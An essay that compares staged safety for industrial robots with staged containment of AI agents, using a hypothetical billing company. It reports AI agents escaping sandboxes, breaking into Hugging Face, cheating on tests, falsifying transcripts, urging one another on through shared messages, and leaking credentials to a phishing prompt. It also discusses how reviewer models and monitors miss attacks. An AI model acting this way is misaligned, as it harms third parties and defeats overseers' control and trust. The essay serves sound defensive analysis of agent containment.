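OpenAI tested its own reviewer, and Anthropic investigated its own models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

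METR, an independent evaluation organisation, will also investigate. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation will initially last eight weeks and can be extended.

Outsiders can also compare models from different companies. The AI Security Institute, for example, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating. It used an AI monitor to detect cheating and checked the monitor against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

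Results like these may not hold for the same supplier's next model. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. The billing company's agent may also misbehave more or less often than the same model did in a hacking test, because its tasks, tools and permissions are different, and because leaking a customer's data is a different failure from cheating on a task.

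Evidence is useful only if someone can act on it to stop a test or hold back a model. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It had also held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the damage the model could do. In both cases, Anthropic itself judged the evidence and made the decision.

Outside auditors could make such decisions less dependent on one company's judgement, especially if they saw the evidence before a release. METR's investigation comes after the harm, and METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is investigating. Both sides must also agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

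An audit of the model's developer also wouldn't cover the billing company's own setup, so the company needs someone who didn't build the system to repeat the tests as well as read the reports. That person could revoke the refund agent's credentials without warning and time how long the refunds continue.

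## Hazards that adapt, spread and have no safe stop

A robot that passes its tests will usually behave the same way next month. Engineers can assume that the arm won't look for a way round its scanner, that a failure in one arm won't make others fail, and that people are usually safe once the arm has stopped. These three assumptions are weaker for AI agents.

### Attackers can try again

OSHA lists the sources of robot hazards, including programming mistakes, control faults, worn parts, interference, power failures and people who enter the robot's space without permission. None of these involves anyone looking for a weakness. OSHA includes even people who enter without permission because they may not know the dangers. If a scanner has a blind spot, workers get hurt only when they happen to walk into it.

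Attackers search for cases that a safeguard misses. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures.

Repetition alone could explain this rise. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

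1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure is lower, perhaps because "about 0.1%" was rounded up from 0.06%, which would give 5.8%, or because some test cases resist every attack. The two figures therefore don't show whether adapting helped the attackers, though they do show how misleading a success rate per attempt can be.

A scanner that missed one entry in 1,000 would also have a 9.5% chance of missing at least one person in 100 entries. But an integrator can count how often workers enter a robot cell, whereas an attacker decides how many attempts to make. If the billing company's agent reads customers' bug reports, for example, an attacker with an account can keep submitting them.

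Attackers can also reuse a prompt that works. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same prompt made Claude leak credentials in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker might need a thousand attempts to find a prompt like that but would then succeed almost every time, so an average miss rate is a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. The company can make the search harder by limiting how many reports each account can send, and by investigating blocked attacks instead of just counting them as successes for the safeguard.

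### Robots face attackers too

Robot engineers have also had to think about attackers. Occupational Health & Safety (2018) warned that a disgruntled former employee could hack a robot and reprogram it to harm people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", according to The Robot Report. *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article by a committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment.

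The new cybersecurity requirements are short; the design clause in ISO's part for integrators takes up less than a page. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on established security standards for industrial systems, and says the committee is still working on further guidance.

These requirements only partly help with AI agents. A factory can lock a robot's controller and keep outsiders' data away from it, but an agent that fixes bugs for customers has to read their bug reports, which may contain hostile instructions.

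A hacked robot is still bolted to the floor, and a fence beyond the reach allowed by its mechanical stops still protects people. In a collaborative application, people depend much more on speed and force limits in the control system, which an attacker might be able to change. Security therefore matters more once the fence is gone, as it does when a company replaces an agent's sandbox with a reviewer model.

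### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent may also search for gaps without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no permitted internet access, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

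The agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software and reached the internet through it. Without any person telling them to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that some exercises were impossible. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first reported that they wanted the answers. OpenAI's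 version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

Unlike a robot arm, which stops when it finds its path blocked, these agents kept looking for ways out after OpenAI had closed some of the gaps. On 5 July, its security team responded to a problem with the installation service by removing exposed credentials, and later rebuilt the service. But the people in charge didn't know how agents had been using it, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. OpenAI's timeline lists both the rebuilt service and agents regaining internet access by another route under 8 July.

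Some agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A robot arm can't tamper with the wire that measures its stopping distance. A company should therefore record its agents' actions somewhere the agents can't write to.

Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 could also escape with suitable tools, and that people are surprised only because they assume OpenAI has better sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is partly evidence of a weak sandbox, and tells us less about how capable the models were. The billing company would still have reason to worry, because its sandbox is probably no better than OpenAI's.

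The missing safeguards are a better reason not to generalise. In OpenAI's later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, so even a hundredfold reduction might have left about seven. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

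### Limits that hold whatever the intent

Anthropic relies on limits in the agent's surroundings because they hold regardless of what the agent or its user intends. These limits work very well when the agent has no access at all, but less well when software blocks the access, because a persistent agent is more likely to find flaws in the software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got out through a service they needed for their work. Schneier (2026) warns in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. So although standard isolation software has worked well for Anthropic, it may not work as well for every model.

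A sandbox, even a perfect one, also doesn't determine what the agent may do with the things it can reach. CoSAI, a coalition that works on AI security, gives the example of a gym agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change.

OpenAI now wants its networks to withstand the failure of any one part, so that a single compromised service doesn't give agents access to the internet or to other internal systems. Category 3 similarly requires protection to survive a single fault. The billing company could apply this by assuming that the agent has already left the sandbox and checking what it would find. If it would find a developer's laptop full of saved passwords, the sandbox is the company's only barrier.

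### Failures that spread

A faulty robot arm can hurt only people within its reach. OSHA notes that the spaces of neighbouring robots can overlap, so one robot may hit a worker who is repairing another. Robots of the same model can also share a software fault, but one faulty arm doesn't cause the arm in the next cell to copy its behaviour.

AI agents can share flaws too, since a company may run hundreds of copies of the same model. They can also pass problems to one another. During the ExploitGym tests, agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave messages in the shared installation service. One agent asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. METR reports that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

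The messages changed what some agents did. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but held back because it recognised this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

This is good evidence that problems can spread between agents, but weaker evidence of how often they will. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most didn't take part, although many may never have found the messages. Many of the agents that took part had been given impossible tasks and were looking for the same thing, a way to fool the scoring system. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

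A company's agents may have less in common, but they still read what other agents write. Willison also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks email, Slack and shared documents could carry hostile instructions between agents, as the installation service did. That would create the conditions for a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

Anthropic employees had a small scare of this kind after the phishing exercise. They were discussing the working prompt on Slack when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Anthropic also warns that hostile instructions can end up in an agent's memory files, which the agent loads each time it starts.

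A simple model of infection, which comes from no robot or AI standard, shows how much the number of readers matters. Let R be the average number of further agents that each hijacked agent hijacks:

R = agents that read its messages × chance of hijacking each reader

If each hijacked agent hijacks R others on average, and R is below 1, one hijacked agent leads to about 1/(1 − R) in total, including itself. If 40 agents read each message and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, R is 0.4 and the total is fewer than two. If the chance is 5%, R is 2, and hijackings can keep spreading until few agents are left to hijack. At the 5% rate, cutting the readers from 40 to 10 would lower R to 0.5 and the total to about two.

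The company can therefore slow the spread even if the model remains just as easy to fool. It could give each agent access only to the messages it needs, and have agents exchange invoice numbers and amounts instead of free text. Anthropic describes a similar design, in which sub-agents read untrusted material and pass on only structured facts. It warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than the material the report is based on.

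### Stopping halfway

Stopping a robot doesn't always make people safe. If an arm stops while it is pressing a hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. DGUV suggests releasing the brakes to free people, but this can make the injury worse if the arm's weight then presses harder on them. *Emergency safety information*, from a robot manual, tells rescuers to make sure first that this won't happen. Moving a larger robot may take an overhead crane. Rescuers may be able to move a smaller arm by pushing or pulling hard enough to overcome its brakes, as Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* explains.

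Robot engineers can look for these dangerous positions in advance and plan how to release people. A stopped arm also usually stays where it is during the rescue.

When an agent stops, the company's other systems keep running. Suppose the billing agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts to a new database, deleting each old record after copying it. A monitor halts the agent after 60,000 accounts. That night, the monthly invoice run reads the old database and bills only the remaining 40,000 customers. Although the agent has stopped, the damage will grow until somebody completes or reverses the move. If the company has also revoked the agent's credentials, the agent can't help with the repair.

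Refusing an action can be just as harmful. Willison describes an experiment in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run a malicious program. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but auto mode's reviewer refused the clean-up command. Refusing when in doubt is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and here the malicious program was already running.

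The company could approve a few clean-up actions in advance, such as ending a program that the agent started or giving up the agent's own credentials. It should define these actions narrowly, because an attacker may try to disguise a harmful command as clean-up.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI believes that hard tasks "without a safe exit" contributed to the Hugging Face incident, since the agents rarely gave up even when a task seemed impossible. It is now expanding training that rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could make agents less likely to keep searching for a way to finish such tasks, but the company still needs limits for when the training fails.

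For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. Stopping this way suits a test or training run, where the main losses from a pause are time and money. An automatic shutdown in the middle of the billing company's move could leave customers without invoices, so the company needs to know beforehand when it can safely stop the agent.

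### Making it safe to stop

Databases have long handled this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. If the agent stops halfway through one, the database discards the unfinished changes and keeps the old state. Within a single database, this can make stopping an agent safer than stopping a robot arm that has trapped someone.

Tasks that involve several systems need a different method. One option is to give each step a compensating action, such as a refund for a charge, and to run these in reverse order if the task fails. Kang and colleagues describe two systems that do something similar for agents. SagaLLM plans the compensating actions when it sets up the task, while STRATUS has a separate agent that tracks completed actions and can undo them. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) instead describes software that holds back effects on outside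 systems until it has checked the whole sequence of actions. Dong reports fewer irreversible failures, with only modest delays and few extra approvals.

These methods work only if someone sets them up before the agent starts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Most of the systems it covers don't record which decisions and actions followed from a piece of information, so nobody can trace what to undo if the information turns out to be false.

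A restored agent may also repeat a payment, as in the earlier refund example. An attacker could exploit this by making the agent crash right after paying. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an agent's action on an outside service happens exactly once.

Compensating actions also need working credentials. If the company revokes the agent's access in an emergency, something else has to undo its actions. This could be a small program allowed only to reverse recorded steps. Ordinary code is probably a better choice than another copy of the same model, which might repeat the mistake.

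*Revisable by Design* argues that the tools used for a task determine how much of the task can be undone, so the company can work this out before the agent starts. The company could then rearrange the move to the new database so that almost every step has a safe stop.

| Step | If the agent stops here |
|---|---|
| Copy the accounts and leave the originals in place | The old database still works, and the company can delete the copy |
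| Compare the copy with the original, including recent changes | The old database still works |
| Switch the billing system over in a single transaction | The system uses one database or the other, never a mixture |
| Keep the old database for a month | The company can switch back if it also copies back any new changes |
| Email the customers and delete the old database | Nobody can recall the emails, and the company can't restore the old database without a backup |

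Only the last step needs approval, because it can't be undone. The company can postpone it until the new database has produced a correct set of invoices. This order uses more storage and takes longer, but the company can now halt the agent as soon as something looks wrong without making things worse.

It should still test this with fake customer data before the real move. It could halt the agent at random points and run the invoices each time. If a customer gets two bills or none, the agent doesn't yet have a safe stop at that point.

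## A staged scheme worked through for one agent

If a factory takes down the front of a robot's fence so that a worker can reach in for finished parts, its engineers have to settle five things. The same five can define a stage for an AI agent, though this definition is adapted from robot practice and doesn't come from any standard.

| Entry | Robot cell with an open front |
|---|---|
| What the new stage allows | A worker may reach in while the robot is running |
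| Safeguard that replaces the barrier | A laser scanner that stops the arm |
| Threshold | The arm stops before a person reaches it, and the stop function reaches level d |
| Evidence | Ten stopping tests with the production load, all passed |
| What brings the barrier back | A failed retest, or a new tool or program |

Without a threshold, the engineers could run their tests and then call any result good enough. The last entry is easy to leave out because nobody needs it on the day the fence is removed.

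### Ladders that describe and ladders that set conditions

Several published schemes sort agents by how freely they work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role. Zheng and colleagues define theirs by what the company lets the agent do, and Khan and Kumar K S propose levels for coding agents.

| Level | The user's role (Feng) | What the company allows (Zheng) | What a coding agent may do (Khan and Kumar) |
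|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Operator, who directs the work | One limited task when a person calls the agent | Suggest code |
| Second | Collaborator, who shares the work | Advice | Edit files with approval |
| Third | Consultant, who gives feedback | A supervised series of steps | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step |
| Fourth | Approver, who settles what the agent can't | Any steps towards a goal, within fixed limits | Run sub-agents that build on one another's work |
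| Highest | Observer, who has only an off-switch | Whole operations, under set policies | Release code unattended, within policy |

Feng and colleagues call their examples "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They also propose certificates, for which a developer would submit an agent to an outside body with evidence that it acts at a certain level and no higher. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. A certificate could show that an agent asks for approval when its developer says it does, but not that asking is enough to make a particular job safe.

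Feng and colleagues would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then adding human help until it succeeds often enough. This measures the least help the agent needs, but a company may want more supervision. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy have a similar limitation because they rely on tests of capability.

Zheng and colleagues set conditions. At their third level, for example, every action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the harm. But they leave each company to define the main condition, acceptable risk.

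Khan and Kumar K S would require at least 95% of the tasks an agent marks as complete to be backed by a check before the agent may run sub-agents that build on one another's work. In their sessions, the share was 42%. An agent would automatically lose its level if a measured figure crossed its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. According to their roadmap, the prototype so far supports only the second-lowest level. It records that a test ran but not whether it passed, so it would count a failed test as proof.

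Other schemes make it harder to move up than down. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, recommends at least three cycles of work without critical errors before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Any team member can demote the AI at once without formal approval. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, a pattern of human overrides triggers a review and possibly a demotion.

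The number of cycles is a poor measure of the amount of evidence, because cycles can contain very different numbers of tasks. Eight cycles of 10 tasks give 80 results, which by the 3/n rule can't rule out a failure rate of 3% even if every task succeeds. Eight cycles of 1,000 tasks with no failures could rule out a rate of 1 in 2,000.

Under the scheme in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent is promoted one skill at a time. It qualifies if people rarely correct its work and do so less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier. Someone must also authorise the promotion. Read literally, this would hold back an agent that had never been corrected, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend testing reviewers with planted cases.

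Many of these ladders rank agents more by how closely they are supervised than by how tightly they are contained, and the two can move in opposite directions. An agent that works unattended in an offline sandbox belongs near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. If the company then lets it go online but requires it to ask for approval first, the agent moves down the scale even though it could now do more damage.

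A risk score can hide the same change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions and puts any agent with a single high score in the top risk tier, so that low scores can't average away a serious risk. But an unattended agent scores high on autonomy even in a sealed sandbox, so it is placed in the same tier as one with access to the live database.

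### How companies loosen containment now

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has three main modes.

| Mode | What the agent can do freely | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, with no network access | The user |
| Auto-review | The same | A reviewer model |
| Full Access | Anything, as far as the sandbox is concerned | Nobody has to |

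The middle mode is a new stage under the five-entry definition, because it uses a different safeguard, which needs its own evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the mode as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox settings stay the same. But according to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent stops for a person roughly 200 times less often, so it can work for long periods without anyone watching.

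Trębacz and colleagues justify the change partly by the risks of approval fatigue and partly by the productivity lost while agents wait. Their test results gave them enough confidence to use auto-review inside OpenAI, where it now accounts for most of the Codex desktop app's usage. They say this growing use makes them more confident about releasing it widely. That is weak evidence of safety, because employees may just like being interrupted less. OpenAI published the test results but did not say what score would have led it to withhold auto-review.

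It does publish one numerical limit. Codex interrupts its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused about 1% of requests. If refusals were independent, three requests in a row would all be refused about one time in a million, so the rule should rarely interrupt harmless work. But it only ends the turn and doesn't move the agent to a stricter mode.

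OpenAI's documentation advises using Full Access only when the user wants Codex to have full access, which gives little guidance on when to choose it. OpenAI is stricter with its own employees' agents. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* allows only the two sandboxed modes, and the agents have no open-ended network access. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines the sandbox and auto-review with agent identities and tools for observing what the agents do.

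Trębacz and colleagues want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could happen as early as late 2026. They don't say what evidence would justify this.

Anthropic's account has a similar gap. The company says it gave Claude internal access that it would have refused a year earlier because failures have become less likely and holding agents back now means giving up more. It attributes its April 2026 decision against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview to the damage the model could do.

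Anthropic weighs risk against benefit in both cases, but gives no figure at which either decision would have changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much safer Mythos Preview would have needed to be for Anthropic to decide differently, or how many failures would make it withdraw Claude's internal access. A company could say what would change its mind, even if there may be good reasons not to reduce such decisions to a number.

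### Four stages for the billing company's agent

The company with the billing software can fill in all five entries for its coding agent. Suppose it can afford to lose $2,000 in a day through the agent's mistakes, and about $2,000 in an average month. All the numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any standard, laboratory or published scheme.

| Entry | 1. Offline sandbox | 2. Approved actions | 3. Reviewed actions | 4. Capped live access |
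|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Edit a copy of the code and test it on fake data | Also ask to download packages and read bug reports without names, up to 20 requests a day | Make the same kinds of request, up to 50 a day | Also release up to 5 fixes a day to the live billing software |
| Safeguard | The sandbox | A developer's approval | A reviewer model | An invoice check that caps changes at $2,000 a day, and a switch back to the old code |
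| Threshold | No outside connection | Escape attempts in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, and developers who refuse three quarters of harmful requests | The reviewer misses fewer than 20% of dangerous requests | Billing errors in fewer than 1 in 100 fixes, and a switch back within 5 minutes |
| Evidence | 10 test connections, all blocked | 300 tasks with no escape attempt, and 15 refusals of 20 planted requests | At most 13 misses in 100 varied test requests | 300 fixes with no billing error, and 10 timed switches |
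| What sends the agent back | Any connection stops all work | An attempt to get round a refusal, or a failed monthly retest of the developers | A failed monthly retest, or a new model for the agent or reviewer | $5,000 of invoice changes in a month, a slow switch, or a new model or tool |

In **stage 1**, the agent can work unattended because it can't reach anything live. A developer reads each fix before copying it out of the sandbox.

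**Stage 2.** At 20 tasks a day, the 300 tasks take three weeks. The company then opens a few network addresses, and a developer decides on each request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best prompt refused about 76% of harmful requests, so the threshold of 15 refusals out of 20 is roughly what people can manage. Reaching it is weak evidence, since a developer who refuses little more than half of harmful requests on average could still get to 15 by luck. The company should allow only requests where a wrong approval would do limited harm. The worst likely outcome here is a leak of the billing code, and a company that couldn't accept that should keep the agent in stage 1.

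**Stage 3.** The company might want a reviewer that catches more than 90% of dangerous requests, which it could show with a test of 30 requests and no misses. But OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions in tests, and a reviewer with that miss rate would fail the 30-request test about 95% of the time. The company can wait for a better reviewer, or accept a higher miss rate and keep the possible damage small. In the table, it accepts a miss rate below 20%. At most 13 misses in 100 test requests would show this with 95% confidence, and a reviewer that misses 9.7% would pass about nine times in ten.

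Suppose an agent makes 20 requests a day and 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. Developers who miss 24.2% of the dangerous ones, as in the experiment, would let one through about every 207 working days. A reviewer that misses 9.7% would let one through about as often at 50 requests a day. A company that switched to this reviewer and raised the volume to 50 would get more work done but be no safer.

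When the reviewer fails a retest, the developers take over again and the limit of 20 requests a day returns. Without the limit, they would suddenly have to judge 50 requests a day while out of practice, and moving the agent back might make it more dangerous. *HAIF* treats a lack of people to check the work as a reason for demotion in itself.

**Stage 4.** The agent affects live systems for the first time. The company runs the old and new code side by side, so every invoice has two totals. If the differences across a day's invoices add up to more than $2,000, the payment system holds the invoices until a developer has looked at them. Some correct fixes will exceed this limit and have to wait too.

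The 300 fixes can come from stages 2 and 3, where developers release them and the invoice check runs alongside. At five a day, collecting them takes 60 working days. If none of the 300 has a billing error, that suggests an error rate below 1 in 100. The agent will release about 100 fixes in a month of 20 working days, so the company can expect at most about one faulty fix a month, and a loss of at most $2,000 if someone catches it within a day.

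The daily cap resets, so it doesn't limit the total over a month. If the agent's changes reach $5,000 in a month, it returns to stage 3, even if nobody has found a mistake. Some of these demotions will be unnecessary. If the agent is in the middle of a release, the company should complete or reverse the release before demoting the agent.

The invoice check also can't detect a data leak. Code the agent releases runs with the billing software's access to customer records, so a fix could leak data the agent has never seen. The company therefore has to stop the billing server from contacting new addresses, and should leave changes to logins and data exports to developers.

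### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Nothing makes $2,000 the right amount to risk, and the committees that write robot safety standards have the same difficulty when they choose a pain limit. But once the company has chosen an acceptable loss, it can't choose the other numbers freely. To lose no more than about $500 in an average month, it would have to show that fewer than 1 fix in 400 is faulty, which takes 1,200 clean fixes, or about a year. It could instead lower the daily cap to $500 and accept that more invoices will wait for a developer.

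The bigger weakness is the assumption that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, which is a guess. If the true share is 1 in 100, a reviewer at the 20% limit would let a dangerous request through every 10 working days instead of every 100. A second developer could audit the requests from stage 2, but it would take 3,000 requests without a dangerous one to rule out a share above 1 in 1,000, or 150 working days at 20 requests a day. The company will have to rely on the guess for months, which is another reason to keep the possible damage small in stages 2 and 3.

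A rough threshold is still useful if the company sets it before the tests. Anyone who thinks it is too lax can then say so before the agent has caused any harm.

### Will anyone move an agent back?

Every week at stage 4 saves the developers time, and whoever moves the agent back will be blamed for the delay. The labs' own reasoning shows this pressure. They cite the drawbacks of holding agents back and making them wait, but these drawbacks grow as agents get better and are never a reason to tighten containment.

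Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos Preview. But holding back a model that most customers have never used is easier than taking away one they depend on.

The company can respond by moving the agent down a stage unless somebody acts. For example, each stage could expire after 90 days unless the team repeats the tests. People who want the agent to stay at stage 4 would then have a reason to produce the evidence. The company could also send the agent back to stage 3 for one day every few months. If the developers can't manage with the agent at stage 3 for a day, they probably won't demote it for a month when something goes wrong.

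If a better model comes out every few months, the company may have to start again before the old one has completed its 300 fixes. It could have the new model fix the same 300 bugs in the sandbox, which might take days instead of months, and then require a shorter period of new work. The repeated fixes are weaker evidence than new ones, because the new model may have seen the old fixes in the company's code.

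A company that can rewrite these rules is not bound by them. It could require someone outside the development team, such as the finance director, to approve any change to a threshold. A customer's contract or an outside certificate would be harder to override.

### Stages and single actions

Deleting the live database is just as dangerous at stage 4 as at stage 1. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. A company could therefore drop the stages and set a rule for each action. Codex already has some rules of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a connected tool's action always needs approval if the tool labels it destructive, although this protects users only if the label is right.

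Some rules should hold at every stage. But a rule for single actions doesn't show how far to trust the safeguard that applies it. If a reviewer model fails its retest, the company has to restrict everything that depended on it, and stages are a simple way to do that. The $5,000 monthly limit covers many releases together, so no check on a single release could replace it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) combines an overall limit with a check on each action. The person responsible sets a ceiling, and software works out how much authority within that ceiling the current evidence supports. Each action must pass a check just before it takes effect. If a trading agent's limit shrinks while an approved order is waiting in a queue, the approval no longer counts. At the billing company, a fix that was waiting for release when the agent went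 back to stage 3 would likewise need a developer.

The evidence can also stop applying even when the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, tests in calm markets no longer justify the agent's authority after a severe disruption. For the billing agent, a new sales tax could have the same effect, because none of the 300 clean fixes would have dealt with it. Shajari tested the system only with a simulated broker. Those tests show that software can enforce such rules, but not that the rules prevent harm.

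An agent can be at different stages for different tasks. Following Weber and Taneja, the company could allow stage 4 for fixes to the layout of invoices and keep tax calculations at stage 2. But each class of fix then needs its own record. Ten classes would take 3,000 clean fixes, or two and a half years at five a day, so the company probably has time for only two or three.
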